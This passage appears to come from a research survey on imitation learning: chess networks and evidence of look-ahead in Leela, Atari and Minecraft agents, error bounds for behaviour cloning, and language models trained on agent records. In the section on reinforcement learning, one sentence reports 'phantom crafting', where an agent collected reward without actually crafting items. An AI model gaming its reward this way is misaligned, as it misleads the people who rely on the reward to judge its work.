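The large model reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level, although the model's rating against other programs was 2299. They suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games more readily, programs exploit the model's tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because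 online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The model also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all led to a near-certain win, it could switch between different ways of winning and make no progress, whereas a planner that had worked out a route to checkmate could follow it. In one position, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, with no guarantee that it would follow through. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the model gave each of them a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

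### Predicting moves or their values

The 270-million-parameter model predicts the values of moves, so its success did not come from behaviour cloning. Ruoss and colleagues compared value prediction with behaviour cloning using models with 9 million parameters. The rating columns show how much higher each model is rated than the cloned model.

| What the model predicts | Puzzles solved | Lead with the same number of games | Lead with the same number of examples |
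|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 move values but only one best move, so the move-value model had far more training data in the first comparison. When each model was trained on 40 million examples, the cloning model was still about 250 Elo points behind the other two, which corresponds to an expected score of just under 20% against either of them.

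Ruoss and colleagues suggest that cloning is limited because its training data include only the moves the expert chose. A label for the best move does not show whether the second-best move is almost as good or loses immediately. When the model that predicts position values plays, the program also helps it by applying the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move. Comparing these positions is a one-step search outside the network.

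### Outplaying the recorded players

A model can outplay the people whose moves it learned to predict. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict transcripts of human chess games one character at a time. The models were not given the rules or shown the board, and each trained only on games by players below a certain rating.

The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first was rated about 500 points higher than the best players in its data. The estimate comes from 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, not against those players.

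This improvement depended on a low *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time instead of sampling moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities. To see why this helps, suppose three players' games contain the same four positions.

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | The model's likeliest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistake | Good move | Good move | Good move |
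| 2 | Good move | Mistake | Good move | Good move |
| 3 | Good move | Good move | Mistake | Good move |
| 4 | Takes a pawn | Takes a pawn | Takes a pawn | Takes a pawn |

In position 4, taking the pawn lets the opponent force checkmate. Each player finds the good move in two of the four positions, and a perfect clone that samples from its predictions also averages two. A model that always picks the move it considers most likely finds three, because this works like a majority vote and removes mistakes that only one player makes. It still repeats mistakes that everyone makes. A planner could avoid the mistake in position 4 by working out the opponent's replies, even if no recorded player ever avoided it.

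Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts cannot beat the best of them if it samples its moves from its predictions, because its average reward equals the average of the experts' rewards. They assume that each expert is equally likely to have supplied the move for any given position. A model that always picks the move it predicts as most likely can beat the best expert, sometimes even when only a minority of the players know the good move.

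For example, suppose two players each know the best move in a different half of all positions and otherwise choose at random among 30 legal moves. A model trained on both players' moves gives the best move a probability of about 52% in every position and each other move less than 2%. The model's most likely move is always the best one, although each player finds the best move only about half the time.

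The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less diverse data, since a vote helps only when the players make different mistakes. They also found that the low temperature helped mainly in a small share of positions. The models that did outplay their players pass the test of improving on the recorded agents, and by a harder standard than beating the average one. But the vote explains their success without planning, so their ratings are not evidence of look-ahead.

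### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for planning inside a Leela policy network that played without search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter one square's representation without changing the others.

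The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its choice of that move should depend on its representation of h4.

Jenner and colleagues found three kinds of evidence that it does:

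- **Altering one square.** They made a small change to each position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the internal activity for one square from the changed position into the original. When they copied the square where the third move lands, such as h4, the odds of the correct first move fell by a factor of about 6.5. This is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square reduced the odds by a factor of only 1.7.
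- **Cutting one connection.** One part of the network often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Removing this single connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than 4 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Reading the future move.** A simple probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

Altering the network's information about a future move also changed its present choice, which is much stronger evidence of internal planning than a high chess rating. However, the alterations only made the correct move less likely. Jenner and colleagues did not run the stricter test of replacing one planned continuation with another and checking whether the network switched to the matching first move.

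The network may also represent less than a full sequence of moves. The threat of checkmate on h4 already exists in the starting position, and only Black's pawn blocks it. A network could represent this threat and learn that drawing the pawn away is good, without working through the moves in order. The opponent's reply was also less important inside the network than the third move. Jenner and colleagues suggest this is because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

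Their selection favours sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece for a later gain. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles and 47% of the original ones, and the evidence is weaker when the squares differ. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) also finds that Leela's look-ahead varies greatly between positions. In some, the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead (counting each player's move as one) and considers alternative continuations.

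### Solutions that Leela finds and then rejects

Leela's policy network sometimes finds the solution to a puzzle but then outputs a different move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move each layer would choose by switching off the contributions of all later layers. They call a puzzle *forgotten* if an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and 23,601 solved puzzles by similar criteria.

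The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on the forgotten puzzles and again found that the network represented future moves and that altering those representations affected its output. They concluded that the look-ahead was working but that the last layers favoured safer moves. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68%. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to counteract this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

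In 97% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that used these ratings to compare just the two positions would therefore have chosen correctly almost every time, but the network's policy output didn't make this comparison.

Some of these solutions may not have come from look-ahead. The middle layers play weakly, with ratings of around 1000, compared with 2268 for the full network. Early layers also tend to rank captures highly, and middle layers rank checks highly, so they could select a winning sacrifice because it is a capture or a check, without calculating that it wins.

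Sandmann and colleagues point out that 63% of forgotten puzzles remain solved until the last processing step of the final layer, which makes it less plausible that a weak layer solved them by accident. But counteracting the network's preference for safety might make a sacrifice more likely whether or not the network had calculated it. The intervention therefore shows more clearly why the network rejected the solutions than how it found them.

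*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler failure in a larger Leela network. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%.

To find out why, they approximated the network with many small components that often have a recognisable role, such as detecting squares a bishop can reach. They then suppressed individual components to see how the move probabilities changed. The network had represented the bishop's support for the queen, but it gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving one of the pawns.

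A search that checked every immediate move would find this checkmate, so the network does not perform even a one-move search reliably. Lin and colleagues also found that it processes candidate moves in parallel rather than one at a time. Many of the components they identified represent attacks and defences on the current board. This information can be enough to recognise a checkmate in one move without representing any later position, so this case is weak evidence of how far ahead the network looks.

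### How much of the future a probe could guess

A probe that identifies a future move may only be predicting it from the current position. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, using a model very different from Leela. They trained an image-editing model on pictures of chess puzzles to mark the best next move, without giving it any information about later moves.

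They then trained probes to find the squares of the opponent's reply and of the player's follow-up move. They excluded squares used by earlier moves, so a probe could not succeed just by finding the move the model was about to mark. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on other inputs. The scores measure how highly a probe ranked the correct squares, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

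| Input to the probe | Opponent's reply | Follow-up move |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Description of the board | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| Description of the board and the correct first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8 | 47.1 |

Another control paired the trained model's activity with the answers for other positions. The trained model's real activity gave better results than every control, so training on single moves seems to have added some information about later ones. But the board and the first move were enough to get most of the score, and the probes don't show whether the model uses the extra information to choose its move. Jenner and colleagues' 92% is on a different measure, so these results don't show how much of it a similar control could explain.

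Other experiments suggest that the image models respond to the position instead of recalling similar ones. Razlighi and colleagues changed one piece so that a different move became best. The image model found the new best move 39.5% of the time, while copying the answer from the most similar training position produced it 6.7% of the time.

But the models do not behave like a search with a fixed depth. Razlighi and colleagues grouped the puzzles by how deep Stockfish had to search to find the answer. A version trained to generate short videos of several moves found the first move in 69% of the puzzles that needed the shallowest search, 48% at depths of 2 or 3, and 45% at depths of 10 to 30. We would expect a fixed-depth search to do much worse on puzzles beyond its depth limit, as the path-finding models did when paths grew too long. The video model might instead recognise patterns that go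 with good moves. These patterns can't be very simple, because a rule that prefers checkmates, then captures, then checks found only 24% of the answers in the deepest group.

The video model's predicted continuations also didn't work as a check on its moves. It predicted the opponent's best reply 51% of the time after a correct first move, but only 29% of the time after a wrong one. Its predicted replies to wrong moves were often too favourable to the player, whose chance of winning was on average 36 percentage points higher than after the best reply.

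Training the model to draw these continuations as well as the first move raised its first-move accuracy from 33.7% to 41.7%, with the same million puzzles and the same amount of training. As with path-finding, predicting several steps can help a model learn to choose its next step better, even if it doesn't use the predicted steps to evaluate that choice.

### Going beyond imitation of a search

Miłosz and colleagues argue that predicting how often a search visits each move is an imperfect way to learn to play without search. The most visited move is not always the one that gives the network its best chance of winning without search. The training games also come from a player that searches, so a network playing without search reaches different positions from those it trained on. The same mismatch makes mistakes accumulate in behavioral cloning.

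They therefore trained a Leela network further by having it play against itself without search and learn from the results. The training penalized it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or increased slightly.

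The gains came mostly from reordering moves that the network already ranked highly. The right move was the original network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Further training moved some of these solutions to the top, but it recovered none that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. This fits Sandmann and colleagues' finding that the network often represents a solution that it doesn't play. The network had learned much of what it needed to solve these puzzles by predicting a planner's moves, but learning from results helped it use that information.

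Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version only on puzzles. It made the largest gains in puzzle accuracy, though its rating in play fell by about 260 points. Research on look-ahead relies mainly on puzzles, but the abilities that help a network find a forced win may account for only part of its strength in ordinary positions.

### New positions, new rules and a new goal

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested whether a chess model trained to imitate moves could handle positions unlike those in its training data. From Ruoss and colleagues' data, they removed positions that can arise only after a pawn is promoted to another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. They did not restrict the model to legal moves.

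| Position | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Starting positions in Chess960 | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The model's knowledge of the rules transferred much better than its ability to choose good moves. On boards crowded with knights and rooks, it usually made a legal move but almost never the best one. It did much better on realistic puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, solving 54.7% of them compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Unfamiliar combinations therefore do not always prevent it from finding a good continuation.

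Mészáros and colleagues tested a move-prediction model on Chess960, which rearranges the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game and so makes memorised openings much less useful. The model usually chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves, but these starting positions have only about 20 legal moves, so a random choice would do so about half the time. They report that in full games the model adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search. The gap was smaller when it played people on Lichess.

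They also tested the model on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. This changes Black's goal as well as the position. Stockfish cannot play Horde, but a related engine can, because its programmers gave it the new rules. The cloned model has no input that could describe the new goal, so it can only apply what it learned from ordinary chess. Its results therefore show how useful that knowledge is for a different goal, not whether the model can pursue a goal it is given.

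Ordinary chess is a limited test of whether models learn how to pursue goals, because both players always have the same goal, which is to win. A model can learn habits that help it win without representing winning as one of several possible goals. The rules also stay the same, so a model can learn what each move does without discovering how an unfamiliar environment works.

The position and the history of the game also contain the full state of the game. A model that imitates Stockfish therefore doesn't have to infer hidden facts behind the engine's choices, as it would when imitating an expert who knows which door hides a prize.

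## Models trained on recorded video game play

Unlike chess, video games have goals and rules that vary from one game to the next, and the screen often shows only part of the situation. In open-ended games such as Minecraft, players also choose their own goals. A model that predicts players' actions in many video games therefore has more chances than a chess model to learn how players reach different goals, but it can also fail in more ways.

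### One model for many Atari games

The original Decision Transformer used a separate network for each Atari game. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained one network on 41 games and held out five others. The training data contain 4.1 billion steps of play by DQN, a value-learning agent. They were recorded throughout DQN's training, so they range from beginner to expert play. The network sees only the last four game frames.

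No single target return suits 41 games, so the model learns to predict the return-to-go as well as the action, and the program uses this prediction to set a target at every step. It gives each possible return R a score of

log P(R | history) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low), with κ = 10,

and then draws a return with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. As in the Decision Transformer's shortest-path experiment, this favours high returns that are still plausible in the present situation.

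For example, suppose the lowest and highest possible returns are −20 and 100, and the model assigns a probability of 10% to a return of 20 and 1% to a return of 80. The second term multiplies the odds of 80 relative to 20 by e⁵, or about 148, so the program requests 80 about 15 times as often as 20.

On a scale where 100% matches a human player, the model scored 126% across the 41 games, compared with 101% for its training data. Both figures average the middle half of the results, to limit the effect of extreme scores. The model beat a transformer trained by behavioural cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues struggled to get good results from offline value learning with one network for all the games. Networks specialised in a single game still performed best. Each model was trained only once, and scores could differ in another training run.

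The model's three best episodes also improved significantly on the best recorded episode in a number of games. But this is not evidence of planning, because a learning agent still makes frequent mistakes, and a model could beat its best episode just by playing consistently well.

Training only on the top 10% of episodes helped the cloned model but hurt the return-conditioned one, which did best with all the data, including the poor episodes. The return-conditioned model's scores also rose steadily as it grew from 10 million to 200 million parameters, while the other methods improved much more slowly or stopped improving.

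To test transfer, Lee and colleagues trained the model further on 1% of the data for each of the five remaining games, which included Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. The model did better than all the alternatives, including networks that had learned only to represent the screen, so learning to predict actions in other games helped with a new one. However, the model still had to train on each new game, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether it could play one without that training.

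### Learning Minecraft from unlabelled video

Most videos of people playing games don't record which keys the players pressed, so a model can't learn to predict their actions directly. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this problem for Minecraft in three steps:

1. They paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. With 1,962 hours of these recordings, they trained an *inverse dynamics model*, which works out the player's action from the frames before and after it.
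2. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with its best guess of each action.
3. A transformer with 500 million parameters learned to predict these actions from past frames alone, which is ordinary behaviour cloning.

Working out an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. Predicting that movement requires some idea of what the player is trying to do. The inverse dynamics model, which works out actions afterwards, correctly identified 90.6% of key presses and needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned model.

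The inverse dynamics model has to learn how actions change the world, and this knowledge seems to transfer well between games. In *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022), Venuto, Yang and colleagues trained such a model on several Atari games, then adapted it to a new one using action labels for only 12 minutes of play. Labeling the rest of the new game's recordings with this model improved the final player's performance by up to a factor of five. The method helped even when the games had no actions in common.

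The Minecraft model trained to imitate recorded play learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and sometimes build a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It also swam, hunted animals and climbed by placing blocks beneath itself. These tasks are hard because the model acts through a keyboard and mouse, at 20 actions per second. Chopping one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacked with a probability of one half at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

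But the model made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44. When Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of the first minutes of a game, it made 2.5 times as many tables but showed no new skills. When they trained it further on recordings of people building a simple house, it made wooden and stone tools and 213 times as many crafting tables as before. If the hourly figure is the right baseline, this is about 40 tables an hour, far more than any player needs. The model had apparently learned how to make a table without learning when one was useful.

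The clone also learned things that its behaviour did not show. Its performance stopped improving about a third of the way through training, but later versions still did better than earlier ones when both were trained further on house-building.

### What reinforcement learning added

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Making the pickaxe requires a long series of items, and the model received a reward for each one. Training took about 1.3 million episodes, equivalent to 25 years of play. The table shows how the result depended on where training started.

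| Starting point | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost nothing; it never collected logs reliably |
| The model cloned from all the videos | Everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but not smelting iron |
| The same model after further cloning on early-game videos | The whole series, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| As above, but without a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy | Only early items, such as planks and crafting tables |

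Reinforcement learning could improve the clone because the clone already collected logs some of the time. An agent that never collects a log by chance never receives the reward that would teach it to do so. The penalty preserved some of the clone's skills that became useful only late in the series, such as using a furnace. Without it, the agent lost these skills while it was still learning to collect wood.

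A misleading reward can still cause problems when training starts from a good clone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes one in the same project that led to "phantom crafting", in which the agent did not actually craft the items. The researchers thought this was the main reason training directly from the clone failed to teach even the steps leading to a pickaxe.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports more recent gains from reinforcement learning, which raised the share of milestones one model completed from 34.4% to 80.0% in one quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% in another. Both quests were held out of the model's training, but they came from a game it had already been trained on.

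### Whether scale reduces causal confusion

The more recent Open P2P project trains models to imitate people playing a variety of 3D games. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues collected over 8,300 hours of play with recorded actions and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Giving the models their own past actions as input made their play more human-like, because people hold a key down for many frames, but it also made causal confusion more likely. At 20 actions per second, a model can usually predict the next action well by repeating the last one and ignoring the screen.

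They first studied the problem in a small simulation based on the driver and the brake light. They measured causality as

c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on).

A model that brakes with probability 0.9 for an obstacle and 0.3 for the light alone has a c of log 3. A perfect driver has an infinite c. Networks with more layers learned to respond to the obstacle faster. A network with only linear operations made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the problem.

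In the real games, Yue and colleagues replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change shows that the model relies on the images. The change increased with both model size and the amount of data, except when the data were very limited.

This is good evidence that larger models trained on more data are less likely to just repeat their past actions, but the score doesn't measure whether a model relies on the right part of the image. In de Haan and colleagues' example, the model that braked in response to the dashboard light would also get a high score, because the light was in the image. The score also kept rising in models that had begun to overfit, so a higher score does not always mean better predictions of new play.

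The largest model played best. In a simple shooting game, it landed 37 more hits than it received, compared with 24 more for the smallest. Yue and colleagues also preferred the largest model when they rated videos of play without knowing which model was playing. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from reduced causal confusion, because size could help in other ways.

Open P2P can also take written instructions. In a maze in the game Quake, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without an instruction, the models never pressed all three. The instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially. But the instruction named the action, so the models did not have to work out that pressing the buttons would open the door.

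### Playing unfamiliar games

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The players had displayed a picture of their controller on the screen, with the pressed buttons highlighted, so another network could read the actions from the video. This network identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. *Cortex* (2026) points out that these action labels, unlike VPT's, do not come from an inverse dynamics model.

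NitroGen completed some tasks in a wide range of games without further training. It did about as well in games that generate a new level each time as in games with fixed levels, so memorising levels can't explain its success.

Magne and colleagues tested transfer by keeping a game out of training, then training the model further on a limited amount of data from that game. They compared it with an identical network that had trained only on the new game. The average improvement was 10% in one game and 25% in another. These are relative gains, so a 25% improvement would raise a success rate of 40% to 50%. In the second game, the gains with 30 hours of data depended on the kind of task:

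| Kind of task | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Tasks specific to the game | 5% |

The model had learned skills that many games share, such as dodging an attack, but these helped little with mechanics unique to one game. If it had learned a general method for working out how an unfamiliar game responds to actions, we would expect a larger gain on tasks that involve those mechanics.

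Models trained on recorded play do much worse on harder tests when they get no further training. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) tested several models on five newly generated games. NitroGen averaged 0.064 and Open P2P 0.037, while Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, averaged 0.328. The comparison puts NitroGen at a disadvantage because it has no input for a goal and must infer the goal from the screen.

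In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the recordings used for VPT and NitroGen do not include the players' goals. They collected 15,700 trajectories from web games, each paired with a written goal and a measure of progress. AI agents generated the trajectories by choosing actions from screenshots or by writing programs that played the games. The researchers then trained a general vision-language model on these trajectories and gave it goals in 50 games it had not seen.

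The model's average progress towards the goal rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. People new to the games reached 69.4%, and the best general-purpose model reached 62.7%, although the games paused while the models chose their actions. The trained model completed 15.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for people.

This is the strongest evidence in this group that imitation can improve the pursuit of requested goals in new games. But the training gave more weight to actions that led to progress, so it used some information about consequences. In a separate comparison with written reasoning switched off, imitation without these weights raised progress from 16.2% to 23.9%, and adding the weights raised it to 28.6%. So most of the gain came from imitation alone, although the model had learned a lot from other data before it saw any of these games.

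### How mistakes accumulate

A policy with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making none in 100 steps, or five seconds of play at 20 actions per second. A skilled Minecraft player takes about 970 actions to make a crafting table, and the policy would have about a one in 17,000 chance of completing that many without a mistake.

These figures are not success rates, because most mistakes in a game are harmless. For example, a player who turns slightly too far can turn back. A mistake is dangerous for a clone when it makes further mistakes more likely, as in the small city.

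The classic limit on the resulting loss, from Ross and Bagnell's work in 2010, is roughly

loss ≤ R × H × ε,

where R is the highest possible return, H is the number of steps and ε is the clone's average error rate in situations that the expert reaches. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals H, which gives the familiar limit of H²ε. One mistake can cost the whole return, and there are H chances to make it.

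Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is often too pessimistic. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, they derive a limit of roughly

loss ≤ R × log(number of candidate policies) / n,

where n is the number of recorded episodes. The length of an episode no longer appears, except through its effect on R. If each step can earn up to 1, the limit grows with H instead of H².

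We can see why by considering whole episodes instead of single steps. Suppose the training procedure has 1,700 recorded episodes and chooses from a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A policy that would depart from the expert's actions in 1% of episodes has a chance of 0.99¹⁷⁰⁰, or about one in 26 million, of matching all the recordings. The chance that any such policy among the million matches them all is therefore below 4%. The result is the same whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

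Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking body and the Atari game BeamRider, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. The gap between clone and expert did not grow with episode length, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

The improved limit has conditions that recordings of people often fail to meet. The expert's policy must be one the model can represent. NitroGen receives only one frame, so it can't represent a player who remembers which corridor leads back to the entrance. The limit also assumes that the policy uses the same rule at every step. People also don't always take the same action in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues prove that the loss from imitating such experts can still grow with H² when every step earns a reward, unless the agent can recover from its mistakes.

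*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as the angle of a joystick, a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For example, an error that grows by 5% per step is more than 130 times as large after 100 steps. Longer demonstrations don't remove this problem.

One remedy is to predict several actions at once, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends for continuous control. NitroGen predicts 16 at a time, and Magne and colleagues found that this made its play more consistent. Another remedy, used for Open P2P, is to train on human corrections. A person watched the model play, took over when it got stuck and guided it back to a normal situation. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data, but they gave the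 model examples of how to recover from mistakes that skilled players rarely make.

### Long goals or short skills

The Minecraft results cover tasks of very different lengths. The times and numbers of actions below are medians for skilled players.

| Task | Time | Actions | Training after which the model could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | 970 | Cloning from online videos, but rarely |
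| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 | Further cloning on house-building |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 | Further cloning on house-building |
| Diamond pickaxe | Over 20 minutes | Over 24,000 | Reinforcement learning, in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes |

Cloning alone therefore produced sequences of up to about two minutes. The other models were also tested on short tasks. Yue and colleagues ran Open P2P for about 90 seconds from each checkpoint in Doom and Quake, and they claim competence only in simple games that need little planning. NitroGen's tasks usually take a few minutes at most. Magne and colleagues say it cannot plan far ahead, and they found no benefit from showing it more than one past frame. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) offers tests at several time scales, which could show more precisely where such models fail.

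These models seem mostly to string together short skills. In Minecraft, the result of one skill often makes the next one obvious, since a player with logs can make planks and then use the planks to make a table. A model can follow such a chain by predicting the usual next step, without representing the item at the end.

Making a diamond pickaxe is the best candidate for a long-term goal, but Baker and colleagues rewarded the agent for each item along the way, so it did not have to work out the order. They saw it return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, which suggests that it was not responding only to the latest frame. Neither they nor the other researchers tested whether the networks represent future steps.

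The agent's results also suggest that it was weaker at reaching the final goal than at the individual skills. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people who were told to aim for the diamond pickaxe. But when people found diamonds, they went on to make the diamond pickaxe about four fifths of the time (12% of all episodes), while the agent did so only about one eighth of the time. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may sometimes have found too few or run out of time.

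## Language models trained on human text and agent records

Recordings of games show what players did, but usually not what they were trying to do. Writing often describes both. Suppose a walker in the small city reports, "I wanted coffee, so I went north, because the other way is muddy, and I was there in four minutes." A list of the walker's actions would show only north, north, east and east. The sentence adds a goal, a reason, a fact about a route the walker didn't take, and a result.

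Unlike the Decision Transformer, which is trained to predict only actions, a language model is trained to predict every word, including the words that report what happened next. For example, a model that has learned there is mud to the east will better predict how a story continues after "She went east in her new white shoes". Learning the consequences of actions therefore directly reduces the model's training loss.

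Text is still an incomplete record. A published proof leaves out the author's failed attempts, much as the routes in the maze data left out the dead ends, and authors act on knowledge they never write down. They also lie, make mistakes and write fiction.

### Models of the people who write

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text can teach a model about its authors' goals, even though the model never observes those goals. He describes writing in three steps. An author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I about what to communicate, and produces a text U. The probability of a text is then

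P(U) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I),

summed over all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. Training shows the model only U. But the beginning of a text is evidence about who wrote it and why, and a model that uses this evidence will better predict the rest.

Andreas claims that language models of the time sometimes formed partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions while predicting text, and that these representations influenced what the models wrote, as an author's state of mind influences what the author writes.

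He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both. Each article lists statements that its author believes, without naming the author. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and an article's first three statements all come from the first set, the odds are 8 to 1 that its author believes only that set.

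Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple probe of the network's internal activity partway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. This is about the best possible accuracy after five statements, because one in 16 of the authors who believe both sets will have drawn on only one of them by then. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first type of author, it wrote articles of that type 89% of the time. These authors have beliefs but no goals, so the experiment supports only part of his argument.

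His other evidence comes from earlier studies of real text:

- Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to indicate whether a review was positive, with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.
- Li, Nye and Andreas studied models that predicted descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. They edited a model's representation of a full beaker to make it empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out.
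- Lin, Hilton and Evans asked questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt and 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%.

The beaker experiment is good evidence of a world model, because changing a represented fact changed the action. The last study comes closer to showing a model pursuing a goal on request. Its prompt works somewhat like a requested return, since it changes which authors the model imitates. But even with the better prompt, 42% of the answers were untruthful, and a prompt that describes an honest expert can't supply facts the model lacks.

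Andreas doubted that such models could plan well. Standard planning algorithms follow many branches and run for as long as a problem requires, while a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each word. He noted that a model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, but these take up space in its context.

### Three stages of training

Andreas's own sample texts came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so they do not show what text prediction achieves alone. The same problem is much greater with current agents, whose training usually has three stages:

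1. The model learns to predict human text.
2. It learns to imitate recorded agent runs. These contain an agent's written reasoning, its actions, such as web searches and computer commands, and the results. This is behaviour cloning, and it can use the same loss as the first stage.
3. It attempts tasks itself, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to success more likely.

The leading agents have been through all three stages, so we cannot attribute their success at long tasks to prediction alone. The effect of the second stage, training on agent records, is also hard to isolate, because the recorded agents are often language models that have already had reinforcement learning. A model that imitates these agents may acquire skills that they learned from the consequences of their actions.

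### Hundreds of billions of words of agent data

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a large version of the second stage in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*. They began with a Qwen model that had learned only to predict text. They trained it on about 300 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) of agent data and related material, then fine-tuned it on complete agent runs. The resulting agent, AgentFounder, answers questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code.

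Much of this data does not come from agents that carried out a task. For one kind, a language model turned facts from the web into questions, then wrote a plan and a first action for each. Instead of anyone carrying out the action, another model judged whether the action was likely to find the necessary information. Discarding the rejected examples raised the share of correct ones from 50% to 82%.

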